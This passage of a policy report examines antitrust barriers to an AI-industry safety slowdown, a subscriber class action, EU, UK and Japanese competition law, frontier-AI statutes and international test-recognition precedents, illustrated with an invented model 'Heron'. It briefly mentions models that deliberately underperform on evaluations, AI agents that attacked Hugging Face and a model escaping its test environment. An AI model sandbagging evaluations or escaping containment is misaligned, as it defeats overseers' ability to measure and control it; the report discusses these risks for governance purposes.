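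The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was hostile from the start to AI companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, meaning that the leading companies might be trying to keep smaller ones out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both. A company that truly feared a race might well ask for both, so the combination isn't suspicious in itself. But regulation can raise the cost of entering a market, and an exemption can let the companies already there stop competing, so together they would do more harm if the companies were insincere. Ferguson may be more open to guidance, since he voted against the agencies' withdrawal of their old guidelines in 2024.

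Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was friendlier. He mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model and said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". His department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. A meeting alone gives a company no protection, but it could lead to a business review letter.

Two former officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a "ruse".

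Part of this dispute arises because people are discussing different agreements. Companies probably don't need an exemption to share a test, as Kanter says, but they probably do need one to cap compute together, as Amodei concedes. Kanter thinks they shouldn't get it. The main disagreement is over whether a company can make its models safe enough by itself. If it can, Kanter is right that coordination adds little. But if a careful company would be overtaken by a careless one, product liability may not be enough, because lawsuits come after the damage and a catastrophe could exceed what any company can pay.

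Outside lawyers mostly take a middle position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts in November whether a coordinated slowdown for safety should get special treatment. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick business review letters. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another pointed out that the engineers' case may prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all, which would make guidance on a pause hard to write. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the answers don't show what the profession as a whole thinks. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the talk of waivers suggests.

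### Buist v. Anthropic

The warnings about private lawsuits came true within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all individual paying subscribers in the United States since 12 September, the day the essay appeared. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes a subscription worth less.

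The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want damages and an order against joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates. The order would leave each company free to take its own safety measures.

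The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They add that people at AI companies acknowledged in July the strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that OpenAI confirmed in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew coordination might be illegal.

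That last argument could discourage companies from consulting the government, which is the opposite of what Woodward wants. Asking for a waiver doesn't prove that anyone went ahead without one. A careful company would ask because the law is unclear.

The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is showing what the companies agreed to. Musk promised nothing, and Altman's promise on embedded evaluators doesn't by itself delay a model. OpenAI had paused training in August, before the essay appeared. Anthropic's later delay supports the plaintiffs' case better, but a company may delay training for its own reasons. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how good the models would have been without an agreement, and how much more they would have been worth to a subscriber paying $20 a month.

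The joint work on standards may be the more important evidence because it involves actual meetings. If the companies discussed only tests at those meetings, the evidence would probably help them. If the court lets the case proceed to the exchange of documents, the plaintiffs could find out whether the companies also discussed release dates or training budgets.

So far the arguments in the case have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest and to send its customers' disputes to a private arbitrator. The plaintiffs opposed both requests in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't show that the companies made an agreement or that one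 would be illegal. But even a weak case can make companies more cautious, because it costs money to defend and could end in triple damages.

### What European, British and Japanese law would add

A US waiver would not protect the companies abroad. In 1988, Europe's highest court ruled on a similar case in which foreign wood pulp producers had coordinated the prices they charged in Europe. Some of them belonged to a US export association that was exempt from US antitrust law. The court held that European law could still apply because the exemption allowed the association but didn't require it. A waiver for AI companies would likewise allow a pause without requiring one.

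Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A compute cap could count as a limit on three of those four. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that the Commission doesn't need to prove a formal agreement and can rely on looser coordination or an exchange of information.

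The article does allow a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions, and leaves real competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions, although the Commission sometimes gives informal guidance on new questions. The promise not to release a failing model might qualify if the test was good and the delay short. A general slowdown would be less likely to meet the last two conditions.

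The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more helpful for a common threshold. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. Heron's test could meet these conditions if outsiders helped to design it and an independent body kept the tasks secret. But if the companies promised to obey the threshold, they would lose this safe harbour and have to defend the agreement on its merits.

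In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group about €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies could legitimately meet to discuss the technology, as they had for years, but not agree to limit its use. AI companies that agreed to stop improving their filters once they passed the Heron test would be doing something similar.

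Private claims can cost far more than the fine. In 2020 the Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. By mid-2026, Mondaq reports, sellers were claiming more than €10 billion in damages, nearly 40 times as much. They may not win all of it, but because private parties can bring such claims, a reassuring letter from an official wouldn't remove the legal risk in Europe or the United States.

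European officials don't seem eager to help with a slowdown. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top enforcer raised concerns in September about the need to regulate AI companies. The headline suggests she believes competition reduces risk. If it does, an agreement to compete less would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

Britain's Competition Act closely resembles Article 101, but it lets ministers exclude an agreement from the prohibition by order if there are exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy. The government did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. It could do the same for an AI benchmark without passing a new act, though the exclusion would apply only under British law. The British competition authority also invites companies to discuss planned environmental agreements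 with it, and has said that it won't fine those who follow its advice. It could extend that offer to AI safety. But the authority is also investigating hotel chains that may have shared information through a common data provider, so AI companies would need to be careful about what a shared tester passes on.

Japan's Antimonopoly Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, but the Japan Fair Trade Commission's guidelines allow an industry to set its own safety standards if they serve a legitimate public purpose, don't discriminate unfairly and go no further than necessary. Companies should also be free to decide whether to comply. They can ask the commission about a plan in advance.

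A Japanese court applied similar ideas in 1997 to makers of toy air guns. Their association had set a limit on the guns' power and pressed wholesalers and shops not to stock a non-member's guns that exceeded it. The court accepted that the limit had a reasonable safety purpose but ruled against the association, partly because its own members were selling guns over the limit.

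## How can a voluntary benchmark become law in one country?

If a law required every developer to take the same test, the companies wouldn't have to risk breaking competition law by agreeing on one among themselves. No country has such a law yet, but there are at least five ways to give a safety promise legal force. Each would have different consequences for the developer of Heron, the invented model that solved 52 of 100 practice break-ins.

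| Route | Who checks | Penalty | How the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice under a statute (European Union) | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Companies choose tests within the code, which officials review |
| Duty to publish a safety framework and follow it (California, New York) | State officials, after the fact | Up to $1 million per violation in California | The company rewrites its framework |
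| Compulsory independent audit (Illinois, and a federal bill) | An outside auditor | In the federal bill, up to $1 million per violation per day | Auditors update their methods |
| Liability for misleading the public | Regulators, customers and investors, after the fact | Orders, damages and sometimes fines | The company changes what it promises |
| Government purchasing | The buyer, or a tester it chooses | Loss of the contract, and damages for fraud | The buyer changes its terms |

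### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The act doesn't specify a hacking test or a score. A code of practice supplies much of the detail, and a company can follow it to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign the code must show its compliance in some other way.

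Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed it was adequate. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). No major Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

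The safety chapter comes fairly close to the Heron rule. Companies must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and decide before release whether a model's risk is acceptable. Their testers must have enough time, computing power and access to bring out what a realistic attacker could get from the model, and must watch for models that deliberately underperform. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company reports the results to the AI Office.

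Heron's developer could meet these requirements with a threshold of 40 tasks, or with 80 if it could justify that number to the AI Office, so the code doesn't guarantee a common threshold. But the code does make it harder to report a score of 35 from a poor harness, because poor elicitation would itself breach the code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and restrict its sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Heron's developer had a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

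The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that they covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. In November the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe. The companies must report serious incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission says it has only asked for information so far.

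Those proceedings could show how far the act reaches. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the office won't apply the rules during testing, but the act applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a developer after an escape but would have little power to check beforehand whether its test environment was secure.

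### California and New York enforce a company's own promise

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they assess models against them. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

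Companies made a very similar promise in Seoul in 2024, but they faced no penalty for breaking it. Suppose Heron's developer has published a framework with the 40-task threshold and the limit of 10 successful attacks in 200. Releasing Heron with the filter that failed 23 times would then break California law, and the state's attorney general could sue.

The law would not stop the developer from initially choosing a threshold of 80. The developer could also raise its threshold from 40 to 60 a week before launch, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The public would see the change, but perhaps only after Heron was already on sale.

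Vague wording also makes enforcement harder. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording was ambiguous. That defence would be harder to make if the framework set a threshold of 40 tasks, so companies have a reason not to publish a number.

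Neither state tests models before release under these laws. Officials depend on what developers publish, the incident reports developers must file, and employees who come forward. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

### What a compulsory audit would add

Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, requires an independent audit. A federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes in detail how such audits could work nationwide. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The bill includes two kinds of audit, which would lead to different conclusions about Heron.

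The simpler one is a compliance audit. Each year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. If the framework set a threshold of 80 tasks, the auditor would find that Heron's 52 was below it and report that the developer had complied.

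The other audit would assess whether the framework is good enough. It would apply only to developers that, over three years, earn more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. They would hire a verification organisation licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the safeguards for both internal use and release reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The verifier could therefore conclude that a threshold of 80 was too high.

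The verifier would send its report to the official and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't rewrite an unwelcome conclusion first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that plan was enough. California's SB 813 also relies on private verifiers, but the federal bill is more explicit about what they must send to the government.

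If the developer broke its framework by selling Heron with the faulty filter for six weeks, it could be fined up to $42 million for a single continuing violation. But a critical report wouldn't by itself take Heron off the market. Only the commerce secretary could do that, through an emergency order, and only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

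The emergency power is more useful for stopping a clear disaster than for enforcing a benchmark. Solving 52 practice break-ins is some evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that a billion-dollar attack is imminent. Under the Heron rule, by contrast, the developer would have to fix the filter as soon as the model crossed the threshold.

### When a broken promise becomes a false statement

A government can sometimes act against a company that breaks a voluntary promise, even without a law on AI safety. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead customers about something important to their decision to buy. State attorneys general have similar powers, and investors can sue if a false statement affects the value of their shares.

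Suppose Heron's developer announces that its filter stops at least 95 percent of attacks, although in its only trial so far the filter stopped 177 of 200, or 88.5 percent. The claim is specific, and the company has evidence that it is false. If the company had instead relied on a later trial in which the rebuilt filter stopped 193 of 200, or 96.5 percent, the claim would probably be honest even if the true rate was 93 percent. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also ban false safety statements, but both exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

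The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. A first case against Heron's developer might therefore lead to an order but no fine.

Liability for misleading statements also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague claim like "safety is our priority" is hard to prove false. Anthropic's move from hard commitments to public targets, for instance, gives a court less to enforce. This liability works better alongside a duty to publish a detailed framework, so that a company can't escape it by saying nothing.

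### Making the test a condition of purchase

Governments can also refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed the test. An agency's contract could require the developer to have Heron tested and to repair its filter before officials use the model. The agency, or a tester it chose, would check the result. If the developer lied about the result to get paid, American law would let the government recover three times its losses.

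National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that AI rules were taking shape outside Congress, partly through government purchasing. It also said the White House was considering an order to restrict companies' efforts to block government uses of their models. A buyer can therefore use a contract to demand fewer safeguards as well as more.

A contract binds only companies that want the business. Unless the contract covered every version of Heron, its developer could sell the government a version with a good filter and sell everybody else one with a worse filter. But a state can often set its own purchasing terms without much new legislation, and the FRONTIER Act would still allow that. Even if federal law stopped California from requiring its own audit, the state could still decline to buy Heron.

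Cybersecurity offers a precedent for writing a benchmark into law, and shows that the law can fall behind when the benchmark is updated. In November 2025 the US Defense Department began to phase in a rule that requires many contractors to show that they protect sensitive information according to a NIST standard. The rule uses the standard's second revision, although NIST had replaced it with a third in May 2024.

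### Should federal law override the states?

Companies would rather follow one American rule than several. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants a national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. But most of these have nothing to do with frontier safety. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed mainly at catastrophic risks from frontier models, and these laws are similar, so Heron's developer would face a much smaller burden than one might expect from the total.

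In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes the privacy advocate Alan Butler as saying that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. He is probably right, since an executive order can't by itself override a valid state statute. But states can still give way to federal pressure. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Utah's frontier bill died in the state senate after a White House letter called it "unfixable".

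Congress can override state law. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published the draft Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into 11 bills, and its frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

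As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. That condition is sensible because the first federal audits might not begin until well over a year after the bill passed.

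On 19 November Trahan proposed a different clause, which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption". Amodei's November proposal also treats federal law as a minimum, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause even if they follow the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't accepted Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to improve its successors.

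If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives. If all of them supported the bill, they would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach but an override would be pretty hard. He suggests starting with measures popular in both parties, or adding AI rules to bills that Congress must pass. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler didn't expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law would be very comprehensive.

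A shared benchmark would make a federal minimum easier to apply. Suppose the federal threshold is 40 tasks and California chooses 30 on the same test. California's rule is clearly stricter, so it would remain in force. But if California required a score below 30 on a different set of tasks, a court would first have to decide which test was harder. Congress could avoid this by requiring states to use the federal test but letting them set a lower threshold. Companies would then measure each model once, although they might still need different safeguards in different states.

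### Who should be allowed to change the test?

If Congress did write the Heron test into a statute, including all 100 tasks and the threshold of 40, the tasks would become public and developers could train their models on them. Within a year or two most frontier models might score 100, and only another act of Congress could replace the test. An agency could act faster, but under the usual American procedure it must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones, which often takes a year or more. Federal rules can adopt only a particular edition of an outside standard, which is why the defence contractors have to wait for a new rule.

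Congress could instead require developers to pass whatever test a private body currently uses. The test would stay up to date, but the body could change what the law requires by changing the test. If the authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning had this power, those three companies could decide when Meta may release a model.

American courts have resisted letting private bodies set rules that bind other companies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set hours and wages that also bound other producers. More recently, Congress let a private authority write horse racing's safety and anti-doping rules, and the FTC could check only whether they were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court ruled against this arrangement in 2022, and Congress then gave the FTC the power to change the authority's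 rules. An AI standards body would probably need similar supervision before its tests could bind other companies.

The EU avoids both problems by putting only a general duty in the statute. Independent experts wrote a code that fills in the details, but they have no continuing power over companies, because officials approved the code and developers can comply in another way. The Commission can also change the computing threshold without a new act. The drawback is that companies can keep choosing different tests and thresholds.

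California and New York let each developer choose its own safety test, so a developer can replace an outdated test in a week. This gives no private body power over its rivals, but it also lets the company that wants to sell Heron decide how dangerous Heron may be.

The FRONTIER Act divides the power between officials and verifiers. A government official would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and review them every year. Verifiers would propose their own benchmarks when applying for a licence and explain how they would keep them current. The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology had made its methods obsolete, which would give verifiers a strong reason to update them.

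The bill also has weaknesses. Two verifiers could use different benchmarks and disagree about Heron, unless the official's minimum requirements for assessments included a common test. Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits. The official could raise the bill's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

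A better law for the Heron rule would let a public testing institute replace the secret tasks without a public consultation. But it would require an agency to set the threshold openly, hear objections and give its reasons, because the threshold is a judgment about how much danger the public should accept. Private experts could help at every stage, but a public official would make the final decision.

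### Would a law freeze the science too early?

Many people who want safer AI worry that the science isn't ready for binding rules. They have good evidence, since scores can depend heavily on the harness. A law requiring SWE-bench Verified two years ago would also have made companies use a test with faulty tasks. Schruers argues that lawmakers should define what an AI audit measures before they require one.

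This is a good argument against writing today's tasks into a statute, but not against requiring companies to test. The EU already asks for state-of-the-art evaluation without naming a benchmark, and Congress could do the same. It could also require developers to let outsiders test their models, to disclose the harness and the number of runs, and to report results that make a model look dangerous. These duties would still make sense if researchers replaced every current test next year. They would also help the science by making results easier to compare.

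But an open duty doesn't settle the Heron case. If the law requires only a good test, the developer can run one, report 52 and argue that the result doesn't justify any safeguards. Somebody eventually has to set a threshold, whether 40 or another number, while the evidence is still incomplete. An agency could start with a provisional threshold that required stronger safeguards but didn't ban a release, and set a date to review it. If the threshold turned out to be too low, some developers would have spent a few weeks repairing filters that were already good enough.

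## How could countries accept each other's tests?

Even if a country writes a good law, a developer that sells abroad may have to repeat the tests in each market. Suppose American testers examine Heron, the invented model that solved 52 of 100 practice break-ins, and its developer then offers it in the European Union, Britain and Japan. If all four governments insist on their own assessment, Heron goes through 400 practice break-ins, its filter faces 800 attacks, and four hired teams each spend 30 days trying to steal its weights. The theft tests alone would take four months if they were done one after another. If one assessment cost $3 million (an invented figure), all four would cost $12 million, which a large developer could easily pay. The delay and the danger of giving four sets of testers a copy of Heron without its filter would matter more.

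Repeated tests also change which models pass. Suppose the rebuilt filter really lets through 3.5 percent of attacks, as it did in its last trial. It would pass one trial of 200 attacks about 90 percent of the time, but it would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one of four such trials through bad luck. A filter that lets through 7 percent would pass all four less than once in a thousand attempts, so four trials protect the public better than one. But if the countries pooled their effort in a single trial of 800 attacks, and allowed at most 40 to get through, the 3.5 percent filter would pass about 99 percent of the time and the 7 percent filter about 1 percent.

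Before Japan gives up its own test, it has to trust that the American testers got as much out of Heron as a capable attacker could, and that they tested the version the developer will sell in Japan. It also has to trust them to report a bad result about an American company, and to tell Tokyo if they later find a mistake. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that evidence from unstandardised tests is hard to verify or reproduce, so this trust would be difficult to build without a common method.

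### Three degrees of agreement

| Degree of agreement | What countries share | What happens to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Shared method | Tasks, harness and scoring rule | Four laboratories run the same test |
| Recognised results | The method and the result | American testers find 52, and the other governments use that number |
| Common threshold | The method, the result and the limit | All four governments require safeguards from 40 tasks |

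A government gives up little by adopting a shared method, because it still does its own testing. Mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates, requires confidence in foreign testers, which inspections can build. A common threshold is the hardest to agree on, because no measurement can settle how much danger a country should accept. The United States would get most of the jobs and tax revenue from Heron, while a country with old hospital computers might suffer more of the damage. Governments would also need a new agreement each time they changed the threshold.

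Existing rules give little reason to expect quick agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold.

Countries could get round this by leaving the threshold out of the common standard. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends this for differences between industries. General standards would define the structure of the evidence and leave "hooks" where each sector adds its own targets and acceptance criteria. Countries could likewise agree on one test for Heron and each set their own limit.

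### Common Criteria: recognition up to a point

For more than 25 years, governments have recognised each other's security certificates for computer products. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory checks a product such as a firewall, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) of May 2000 committed members to accept each other's certificates up to level 4 on a seven-level scale.

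The levels measure how thoroughly evaluators checked a product's security claims, not how secure the product is. The manufacturer often wrote those claims itself, much as AI developers now write their own safety frameworks. Two products certified at the same level could therefore have been checked against quite different claims.

In September 2012 the members agreed to rely more on collaborative protection profiles, which are common requirements for one type of product. CCRA's *Vision statement* proposed that technical communities write a profile wherever several manufacturers made similar products, and that recognition be based on the "achievable common level". Without such a profile, members would accept certificates only up to level 2. According to CCRA, every country supported the profiles, but two objected to lowering the limit to level 2. The new arrangement kept that limit. It was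 ratified on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, the German certification body.

The arrangement has probably lasted because members have to trust one another's work only where they can check it. They inspect each other's certification bodies, and they can refuse a certificate for products that protect classified information. Countries that can't do the testing can also join. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "Certificate Consuming participant", which means that it accepts certificates but doesn't issue them. The EU has built its own scheme on the Common Criteria, and CSEC, Sweden's certification body, has procedures for running the two side by side.

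Certification was slow. Microsoft got a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, more than two and a half years after it went on sale. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread through computers running it. An AI model might be obsolete before such a certificate arrived. A certificate for Heron could also become wrong without any change to Heron, if somebody found a harness that raised its score from 35 to 52. The certificate would need an expiry date, and testers would have to withdraw it sooner if they learned something new.

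The 2012 reform is the most useful part of this precedent. The members had shared a vocabulary and a scale for years before they concluded that they also needed common requirements for each type of product. The Heron test would be equivalent to a profile, and AI institutes could start with it.

### Basel: a common number without a treaty

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors and central banks, agreed on a common minimum for capital, which is roughly the money a bank can lose before its depositors and other creditors lose theirs. Under its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), international banks were to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, half of it in core capital such as shareholders' equity.

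Risk weights reflect how likely a type of borrower is to default. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 percent, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital. A home mortgage had a weight of 50 percent, so €100 million of mortgages required €4 million. A loan to the government of an OECD member could have a weight of zero and require no capital.

The Committee could not impose any of this. Each of its twelve member countries decided how to put the accord into its own law. American regulators finalised their rules in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the accord.

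Several things helped the Basel Committee's members agree on a minimum capital requirement for banks. They supervised most of the world's large international banks and wanted to stop banks from gaining an advantage through weaker rules at home. The United States and Britain had also agreed on a common approach in 1987, which raised the possibility that they would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Countries also remained free to set a minimum higher than the agreed 8 percent. A common AI threshold could likewise set a minimum level of protection and let countries require more.

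The accord set a single number but was not fully uniform, because national authorities could choose whether banks counted part of the unrealised gains on shares they held as capital. Japan allowed this, with the 55 percent discount that the accord required, so a gain of ¥100 added ¥45 of capital. When Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989, much of that capital disappeared.

Banks also adapted to the rules. A promise to lend for more than a year counted at half its value, but a shorter promise counted at zero, so banks began to offer 364-day promises. South Korea's banks were classified as safer when the country joined the OECD in December 1996. The weight on long-term loans to them fell from 100 to 20 percent, which cut the capital that foreign lenders needed by four-fifths. A year later South Korea needed an international rescue. An AI developer could likewise tune a model to score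 39, or a government could classify a company's laboratory as competent for reasons unrelated to its skill.

By 2012, the Committee had replaced the 1988 accord with more complicated standards, and that year it began systematic reviews of its members' rules. In December 2014 it judged the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant". The EU's worst grade was for exempting certain derivatives from a capital requirement. The review couldn't force the EU to end the exemption, and the EU kept it.

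Another review, which the Committee published in 2013, compared how 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans with their own models. In extreme cases, the differences were big enough to move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent to 8 or 12 percent. Supervisors had agreed on the threshold, but banks were still measuring differently. Governments would have the same problem if they all adopted a limit of 40 tasks without agreeing on a test harness.

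The biggest difference between banking and AI is the pace of change. The Basel accord took several years to negotiate and gave banks another four and a half to comply, which was reasonable because loans changed little between 1988 and 1992. Governments could copy the accord's legal form for AI, but they would need to revise hacking tests far more often because those go out of date much faster.

### Aviation: who checks the checkers?

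In civil aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires a state to accept another state's certificates of airworthiness if they were issued under rules that meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). States certify aircraft and airlines, while ICAO audits each government's laws, resources and capacity. The audits don't cover airlines or airports, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

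For decades nobody audited the states systematically. ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution* says compulsory audits began in January 1999 because of widespread concern about weak supervision. ICAO reports that by January 2025 auditors had examined 187 states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic.

Auditors work through a standard list of questions on topics including a state's legislation, inspectors and accident investigations. Each unsatisfactory answer lowers the state's overall score. The average score for audits from 2022 to 2024 was 68.67 percent, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. States did worse on qualified technical staff (63.21 percent), continuing surveillance (63.07 percent) and resolving the safety problems they found (57.14 percent). Ten audits or other visits were postponed at the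 request of the states concerned.

These scores suggest that having rules is easier than enforcing them. A similar audit of AI regulators should therefore check how many people can run the Heron test and what happened the last time a model failed, as well as whether a law exists.

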